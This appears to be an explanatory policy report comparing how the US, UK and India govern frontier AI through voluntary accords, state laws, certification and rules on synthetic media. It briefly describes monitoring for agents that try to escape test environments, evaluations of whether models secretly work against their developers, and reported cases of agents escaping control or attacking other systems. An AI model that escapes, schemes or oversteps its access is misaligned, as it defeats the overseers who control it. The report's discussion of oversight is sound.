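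A bank applying the standard would write an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the agent's risks and its effects on customers, audit itself regularly and correct any problems it finds. An outside body can then certify the bank. The certificate covers how the bank manages AI, not the agent itself, which could still make bad mistakes.

Adopting international texts is cheap and helps Indian exporters, because foreign customers recognise the same certificate. Indian firms use this standard, and the IT services company Infosys announced its certification in 2024. But such companies sell mainly to clients abroad and might have sought the certificate even if the bureau had not adopted the standard, so their certifications are weak evidence for the effect of Indian policy.

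In July 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Center (TEC) published a voluntary procedure for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The assessor first estimates how much harm bias in the system could do, then chooses fairness measures and sets limits for them, and finally tests the system.

Suppose the bank's agent resolves 90% of requests in English and 72% of similar requests in Bengali. The difference is 18 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.90, or 0.8. If the assessor had set a minimum ratio of 0.9, the agent would fail, and the bank would have to improve its Bengali or send those customers to human staff. Setting the limit before the test matters because a bank that saw the result first would be tempted to accept 0.8. The method is harder to use for caste because few banks record it, so an assessor would have to guess it from surnames or recruit volunteers.

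In late 2024, TEC sought comments on a similar procedure for robustness. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or hostile. TEC wrote the procedure for telecoms networks and digital infrastructure, but the same idea applies to the bank's agent. Testers could send it misspelt messages, or requests that switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

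The British code and the American tenets do not require developers to run the Bengali test. The Indian procedures would not cover the thief with the doctored invoice unless the assessor thought to include that attack. A careful bank would use both kinds of guidance, and an Indian bank is free to do so.

No company is publicly known to have received a fairness rating under TEC's procedure. The India AI Governance Guidelines let companies decide whether to use such tools, and TEC has no authority over banks, which the Reserve Bank of India regulates. A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank recommended in August 2025 that lenders adopt board-approved AI policies, but no Reserve Bank rule is known to require either of TEC's procedures. If a bank's supervisor asked for a fairness rating at the next inspection, the bank would probably obtain one within the year.

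## What have AI companies promised to do voluntarily, and who checks?

AI companies have made four main sets of joint promises since 2023. No government agency has the job of checking whether the companies keep them. Outside researchers have tried to check, mostly by reading what the companies publish. Under the newest set, the White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to hire outside auditors, but each will choose its own.

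### Washington, Seoul and New Delhi

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at President Biden's White House. They would test models for dangerous abilities before release, with outsiders' help. They would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

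The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024, were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. None of the other three sets includes a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can set them high to avoid stopping.

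Vaishnaw announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that foreign frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI had agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. The companies also agreed to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures. Both promises suit India's priorities, but neither requires a company to plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

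| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | Foreign frontier developers and Indian firms | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| **Main duties** | Test models, protect weights, share information, label AI content | Set risk thresholds and stop if safeguards can't meet them | Share usage data, improve multilingual tests | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
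| **Deadline** | None for most duties | Framework due by February 2025 | None in the government's announcement | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, set after signing |
| **Reporting** | Public reports on new models | Public framework; sensitive details may go only to governments | Aggregated usage data | To the board committee; no duty to publish |
| **Penalty for failure** | None | None | None | None |

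### The accord's four layers

Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with an executive from each of the six companies, including Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both the 2023 and the Seoul promises, did not sign this accord.

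The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures the models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and oversees the fixes.

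For example, a company training an AI agent might have software that alerts staff when the agent tries to leave its test environment. The internal team could stage an escape to test the alert. The auditor could then review old alerts and find that staff had ignored a third of them. The committee's directors, who don't run the training programme, would ask the chief executive why.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies already use much the same arrangement. The arrangement does not leave the hardest decisions to the engineers, whose employer may earn a great deal by releasing a model early. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, so the directors could ask for improvements and still let the launch go ahead.

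Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What did the companies agree on 3 December?

The accord itself contained no dates. The companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed some when they met on Thursday 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All six signatories attended, with SpaceX representing Musk's AI business. The statement sets out this timetable:

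- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will introduce its controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for those controls in place.
- **Also by 31 January 2027:** each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gave the same dates on 4 December, but it carried the same Reuters report, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's account of the statement, *EUA* (2026), agrees on the dates and adds that the December announcements must include a timetable for controls in critical areas such as cyber security and biosecurity.

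The committee meeting is therefore a target, while the other items are commitments. A company also meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not started work. The published accounts give no date for completing a first audit.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will audit, which is slightly awkward. Starting early could help, because an auditor can warn a company that a proposed control would be impossible to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards in January may be reluctant to criticise them in June.

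### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Avani Desai, chief executive of the cyber security assessment firm Schellman, calls this question the accord's main gap. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune, she notes that the text does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a friendly one, and both would have kept the promise. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties to the company, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their work. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but these requirements are also ordinary practice in financial auditing.

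Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government will not appoint a common auditor and that the accord sets no single testing method. The six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. At the December meeting, they chose to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and acknowledged that audits of their internal controls need separate standards.

Clayton, who chairs the White House AI task force, may let AI companies create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could set qualifications for auditors and make their results comparable. But the companies being audited would run it, unless its rules gave outsiders a majority.

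OpenAI has gone furthest in public. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators and linked them to its promises under the accord, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
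- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will help to analyse and debug models while they are being trained.

The evaluators can receive source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and time with the engineers who built them, which is much more than a tester gets from the public product. Apollo's and METR's work comes close to what the accord describes. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers and it will help improve the models it studies, though Goodfire also plans to publish its findings.

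All four specialize in AI, and none is a traditional audit firm. Desai argues that a proper assessment needs expertise in both AI and auditing, since a researcher who can make a model misbehave may never have checked whether a company's managers follow their own procedures. She points to a new service, run jointly by the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC, that combines a standard examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

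OpenAI announced the agreements the same week California sued it over the loss of control of its agents. The company may well have planned them earlier, but it had strong reasons to look cooperative that autumn, and it may have fewer when the agreements come up for renewal.

### How well have companies kept their earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the 2023 promises. It uses a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight promises, based on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was just over half.

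The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%. The scores measure what companies disclosed, not how well they guarded their models, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed descriptions of security measures would help attackers, but a promise that outsiders cannot check gives the public little reassurance, even if the company keeps it.

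The Seoul promises had a deadline, which seems to have helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed, so the promise mostly confirmed their existing policy. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and later made the GLM-5.2 model, did not have one.

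A published framework can still be weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion from all 12 would have scored 52%. The criteria are stricter than the commitments the companies made in Seoul, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments.

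Individual cases are easier to judge:

- **Kept:** in July 2023 the companies promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later.
- **Late:** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that the 2023 promises called for and published one about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental.
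- **Missed:** xAI had only a draft framework when the Seoul deadline passed. It promised a revised version within three months and took six.
- **Weakened:** in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights to exclude some sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model covered by that standard.

OpenAI also changed its safety framework in April 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public explanation and a judgement that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, competition could lead OpenAI to lower its safety standards.

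### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Speed is the clearest advantage of voluntary commitments, because models can change a great deal in the years it can take to pass a law. The six companies expect to have auditors about three months after signing the accord. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and Britain's Labour government has yet to introduce the binding rules it promised in 2024.

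The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a second argument, for flexibility. The institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, supports letting companies choose their auditors because a government licensing system might be slow and keep out good newcomers. Technical rules can also go out of date quickly. A law written in 2023 might have required careful tests of chatbots' answers but overlooked agents that break into other computers.

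This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into law, but a weak one against requiring companies to be tested at all. Legislators could require independent audits and leave the methods to specialists, and some American states are already moving towards this. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Cooperation is harder to assess. Like the developers that work with the UK institute, OpenAI is giving its evaluators generous access without being legally obliged to. But the company chose the evaluators and agreed the scope of the work with them. An evaluator who hopes for another contract or continued access has a reason to soften bad news. Good evaluators can resist that pressure, and publication makes this easier because readers can see what they found. The accord doesn't require publication, so a company could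 announce that it had completed its audit without revealing poor results.

The Cato Institute notes that a company could still face a Federal Trade Commission case if it claimed to follow the accord and did not, because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public. Ferguson, who chairs the commission, is also a vice chair of the force that oversees the accord. Deception would be hard to prove, because the accord requires "robust" controls without defining the word, and a company with almost any controls could argue that it had complied.

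The administration has hinted at tougher treatment. In October the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. It has not published a list of sanctions for breaking the accord. The Cato Institute worries that officials could improvise them, for instance with export controls like those the Commerce Secretary imposed on Anthropic's models in June. Companies would then face the uncertainty of regulation without the protections it provides, such as published rules and a right of appeal.

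Promises also bind only the companies that make them. A new laboratory could build a frontier model without signing anything, and the accord covers no Chinese developer. British and Indian users will depend on the American signatories' controls, but their governments have no role in the accord and no right to see the audit reports. The UK institute could ask for the reports through its existing relationships with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. India has no comparable relationship, but it could require companies that sell AI to its government to share them.

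## What does the law require of AI developers in each country?

None of the three countries has a general national law on the safety of frontier AI. In the United States, some states have partly filled the gap, mainly by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. The United Kingdom applies older laws to AI, often through industry regulators. India has detailed rules on deepfakes but none written for frontier models.

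The US Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, and states were legislating in its absence (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). AI companies must still obey general federal laws, such as those against deceiving customers, but no federal statute requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it or to publish the results.

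### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because the threshold is based on computation rather than capability, a company can work out whether a model exceeds it before anyone has tested the model, but the threshold may miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

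A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident counts only if a model contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

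SB 53 turns the Seoul promise to publish a framework into a legal duty, but it still lets each company choose its own limits, which is the main weakness of that promise. A developer breaks the law if it misleads the public about a danger or ignores its own framework, but not merely by releasing a dangerous model that its framework allows.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so damage to its reputation might matter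 more than the fine.

Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be optional, and a certified developer could use the certificate in its defence if someone sued over harm. This would give companies a reason to seek outside checks, but if certifiers competed for clients, they might do so by being lenient. Developers with customers in Illinois also need to follow that state's SB 315.

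Similar ideas have spread to Republican states. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing threshold and would have required safety plans, incident reports and, for chatbots popular with children, a child protection plan. It failed in 2026 after the White House intervened, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Can the White House set state law aside?

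Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Overriding a state law normally requires a federal statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under one. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband programme funding, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. The order does not repeal any state law, so companies covered by SB 53 must still comply with it.

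In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that says federal law implicitly displaces state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the stronger case on the statement itself, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can read it differently.

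In Colorado, the campaign succeeded without a court victory. The state's 2024 act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it.

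In Utah the White House only sent a letter, telling the state senate's majority leader on 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, defeated a sitting state senator in June and plans to reintroduce it. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the technology industry had asked him to veto it. The administration's pressure therefore seems to work best on states that already have some reason to yield.

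### What would Congress's bill displace?

The most important federal proposal began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

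Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that pass California's computing threshold. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding openness about risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

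Those three areas include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Much would depend on what "new" means. California's act might remain in force if the word covers only obligations that states create after the federal law passes, but the act's most important parts might not if it covers anything beyond the federal requirements.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would set a minimum standard instead. If the federal law required companies to report incidents within seven days, that limit would replace California's 15-day limit, but New York's 72-hour limit would stand because it is stricter. Comparing whole laws is harder, since one state might demand faster reports and another more thorough audits. Without a clear test of which law is "more protective", courts could spend years deciding.

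The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027. Broad pre-emption is now much less likely, because a bill to override state AI laws would then have to pass a Democratic House.

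It does less to make a federal safety law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to block a vote), so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. If every member voted, the Democrats would be 31 votes short of the 290 needed in the House and 11 short of the 67 needed in the Senate. Republican support is possible. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House has more than two dozen members, and an NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters.

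The new Democratic majority can investigate on its own, since congressional committees can summon executives and demand documents without the president's signature. Democrats have signalled that they will ask whether AI companies disclosed safety incidents. Hearings can't impose legal duties on developers, but legislators could use them to learn which duties the law is missing.

The states may move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general can sue AI companies under existing state laws as well as enforce new ones. Florida is already asking a court to restrict OpenAI's development of future models as part of a child safety lawsuit, according to the law firm TLT (2026). If Florida won, the court would impose limits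 on OpenAI that no legislature had adopted.

### One national rule or fifty?

The industry's best argument is that a product sold everywhere needs consistent rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a Washington panel on 1 December that some laws already conflict, requiring websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can keep to do so. He added that the costs fall hardest on small businesses. That is true of many state technology laws, but it is a poor objection to SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

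CCIA also estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, so counting introduced bills greatly exaggerates the number of rules a company has to follow.

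Fiefia argues that the states are trying out ideas for Congress. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to write their own.

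Butler's approach fits frontier models best. A model that helps someone make a weapon in Ohio endangers people in California, so fifty separate safety standards make little sense in the long run. But Congress has not yet written a national standard. If it overrode the state laws before writing one, the largest developers would have no specific safety duties.

### Britain regulates whoever uses the model

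The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that British law applies mainly to the organisations that use AI systems rather than those that design them. A bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money is accountable to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). An employer that uses the same model to choose staff must obey equality law. The developer has its own duties if it handles personal data, but no law requires it to show any regulator that the model is safe.

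The advantage of this system is that each regulator knows its industry. TLT describes an FCA review of how financial firms are preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The FCA found that these models expose software flaws faster than many firms can respond, and that good controls and human oversight matter more than the choice of model. An office responsible for all AI might not know enough about banks to reach that conclusion.

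However, if a fault in the model affects every bank, the FCA can press each bank to protect itself but cannot order the developer to fix the model. No British regulator can test a model before its release or block the release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that large developers can use contracts to pass liability to their customers, who often have less money and know less about the system. A small recruitment firm could have to pay for discrimination it had no way to detect.

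### The bill that keeps receding

In January 2025 the UK government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Almost two years later, and after a change of prime minister, the government has not introduced a bill.

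The UK government's language on regulating AI has become less definite. On 23 September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" on cyber defence, as Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported. Ministers do intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it covers essential services and their suppliers, not the safety of frontier models as such.

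### Ten gaps, and how many California has filled

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed case for a frontier AI law, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's protections. The table compares them with SB 53, because ministers looking for a model would naturally start with a law that already binds the largest American developers.

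| Gap in the UK | Does California's SB 53 fill it? |
|---|---|
| **Definitions of acceptable harm and risk** | Partly: it defines catastrophic risk, but companies set their own limits |
| **Legal power to obtain access to models** | No |
| **Independent verification of safety claims** | No: companies disclose only how far outsiders took part |
| **Controls on training, internal use and containment** | Partly: companies must plan for risks from internal use and report on them |
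| **Safety evidence before release** | Partly: companies publish a summary, but nobody has to approve it |
| **Mandatory incident reporting** | Yes |
| **Power to restrict or halt deployment** | No |
| **Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse** | No special rule for open-weight models |
| **Liability and redress** | No new right for victims to sue |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes |

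A British copy of SB 53 would therefore fill two of the ten gaps completely and three in part. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill that goes much further in the next session of Parliament. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to prove their safety claims and give independent evaluators proper access. A significant change to a model or its safeguards would trigger a new assessment. The proposed regulator could also suspend a service already running, according to SCL.

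Developers assured MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but the committee heard that each company judges its own models against its own threshold.

The committee also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside specific rules, digital rights, criminal offences for misuse and an international convention. A general duty can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, such as an AI agent that attacks another company during a test. But developers can't be certain how much prevention is enough until a regulator or court decides, so the duty would need detailed guidance to be fair.

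### A second committee wants a wider law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, had called for a bill two months earlier, on 14 September. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. It heard evidence about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling systems that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason.

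Its bill would rank AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would face few rules, some high-risk systems would need approval before use, and the law would ban the worst uses, possibly including subliminal techniques. Companies would have to tell people when AI played a part in important decisions about them. A single regulator would oversee all this and could punish companies that broke the rules.

The business committee could ask a developer whether its model might help someone attack a power station, while the human rights committee could ask the same developer whether an employer could use the model to reject disabled applicants unfairly. One law could cover both, but a minister who tried to settle every question about AI in a single bill would give its opponents many more reasons to delay it.

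The government had until 14 November, two months, to reply to the human rights committee. It is not known to have replied to either committee. Burnham's statement of 30 November, published by 10 Downing Street, comes closest to a reply. It calls for developers to report incidents and for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, which are two of the business committee's demands. But Burnham presented them as aims for an international agreement and did not promise to put them into British law first. The business committee had warned ministers not to let the search for a treaty delay protection at home.

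### Would a British law help?

Supporters of legislation can point out that the AI Security Institute lost access in September, and that it cannot make a company act when they disagree about a model's safety.

In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) raise several objections to the human rights committee's plan. An act takes time to draft, so it can't deal with immediate risks. Developers update their products constantly, so a rule written for one version may not suit the next. A single regulator might also lack the specialist knowledge needed in fields as different as health care and law.

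The objection about time is the weakest, because it would have been just as true in 2024, and a bill introduced then might be in force by now. Constant updates are a difficulty, but the business committee's plan deals with them by requiring a new assessment only when a change is significant. Specialist knowledge is a good reason to leave banks to the FCA, but that reason doesn't apply to the training of a frontier model, which no existing regulator supervises.

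British regulators could block the sale of a dangerous model in Britain, but they could not stop a developer from training it in California. This favours a narrow law, limited to access, evidence and the power to suspend a service in Britain, because those are the provisions the government could enforce.

### India's rules on synthetic media

India's most specific AI rules concern realistic fakes. In February 2026 the government amended its IT Rules, effective 20 February, to cover "synthetically generated information". The term covers sound, images and video that a computer has created or altered so that people would probably mistake them for a real person or event. Ordinary editing, such as correcting the colours in a photograph, does not count.

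The amended rules apply to intermediaries, the Indian legal term for services that carry or store information for other people, and include specific duties for those that offer tools to make synthetic media:

- **Labelling:** a service must put a clear label on synthetic images and video, or a spoken notice on synthetic sound. It must also embed lasting data about the file's origin where this is technically feasible.
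- **Prevention:** it must take reasonable technical steps to stop users from making unlawful material, such as sexual images of children or forged documents.
- **Declaration:** a large social media platform must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, check their answers and label the material.
- **Removal:** a platform has three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, where it previously had 36. For intimate images shared without consent, it has two hours from the victim's complaint.

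The US also has a federal law on intimate images, but it gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. India's shorter limit could spare a victim thousands of extra views. The three-hour limit for other content is harder to defend. A platform that receives a government notice has little time to check whether the post is a malicious fake or a lawful joke about a minister, so it will probably remove the post in either case.

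A service that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection that stops courts from holding it responsible for what its users post. This is a serious threat to a social network with hundreds of millions of users. The effect on an AI developer is less clear, because its model writes the answers rather than passing on what users post. If courts decide that such a company is not an intermediary, it would have no safe harbour to lose and could argue that the labelling duties do not apply to it.

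India's definition of synthetic media also leaves out plain text. A service would have to label a fake video of a minister made by its chatbot, but not the chatbot's written instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Other Indian laws might punish a person who used those instructions, but none is known to require the developer to test whether the model could provide them.

### The data protection timetable

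India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the government did not issue the rules needed to apply it until November 2025. The rules take effect in stages. The provisions creating the Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and those on consent managers (services through which people control their permissions) followed a year later. The main duties on companies are due to start in May 2027.

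From then on, an AI company will need a lawful basis, usually consent, to use the personal data of people in India. It must explain what it uses the data for, keep the data secure, report breaches and respect people's right to have their data corrected or erased. It will also generally need a parent's consent to handle the data of anyone under 18, which could be difficult if its chatbot is popular with teenagers. The largest penalty is ₹250 crore, about $28 million, for failing to take reasonable security measures.

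The act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer may be largely free to train a model on their public posts. The developer must still protect what they type into the chatbot.

### Does India need more than its existing laws?

Indian officials want to use existing laws where they can, to avoid adding to the regulatory burden. According to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, they also plan a liability framework for harm caused by AI and standards for testing AI systems. The consultation paper was still under internal review when NDTV published its report. It must then go to other ministries and the public before anyone drafts a law, so binding duties are unlikely to arrive soon.

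The case for restraint in regulating AI is stronger in India than in the US. India has few companies that could train a frontier model, and a costly licence might discourage them without making American models any safer.

NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the IT Rules could serve as a stopgap but not a permanent solution, because the law should cover people who use AI as well as intermediaries. She wants specific crimes for the misuse of AI, mandatory watermarks and stronger privacy protection. New crimes might deter fraudsters who clone voices, but they would do little about models that cause harm no one intended. Requiring developers to test the most powerful models, with a threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, would address that risk more directly and cost Indian industry very little.

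### One model released in three cities

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a frontier model in California, London and Bengaluru on 15 December 2026. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. It answers questions and makes realistic images, video and speech, and it has several million users a month. The table lists the company's main duties, on the assumption that Indian law treats the service as an intermediary.

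| | California | London | Bengaluru |
|---|---|---|---|
| **File** | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the emergency services office | No frontier safety filing | No frontier safety filing |
| **Test** | No set tests, but the company must carry out the assessments in its own framework | No test for dangerous capabilities; an assessment of privacy risks where these are likely to be high | No test for dangerous capabilities; technical measures against unlawful synthetic media |
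| **Disclose** | Safety framework, a report on the new model and, under a separate law (AB 2013), a summary of the training data | How the company uses personal data | Warnings to users about illegal uses; fuller privacy notices from May 2027 |
| **Label** | Hidden markers in images, video and sound, an optional visible label and a free detection tool, under SB 942 | No general duty | A visible label or spoken notice on realistic synthetic media, and embedded data about its origin |

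The company does not need permission to launch in any of the three cities. It could invite the UK institute to test the model first, but the law would not require it to. If it opened an office in New York, it would have no duties under the RAISE Act for another 17 days.

The penalties are out of proportion to the risks. British data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $80 million for a company with revenue of $2 billion. California could seek at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53, even one that concealed a catastrophic risk.

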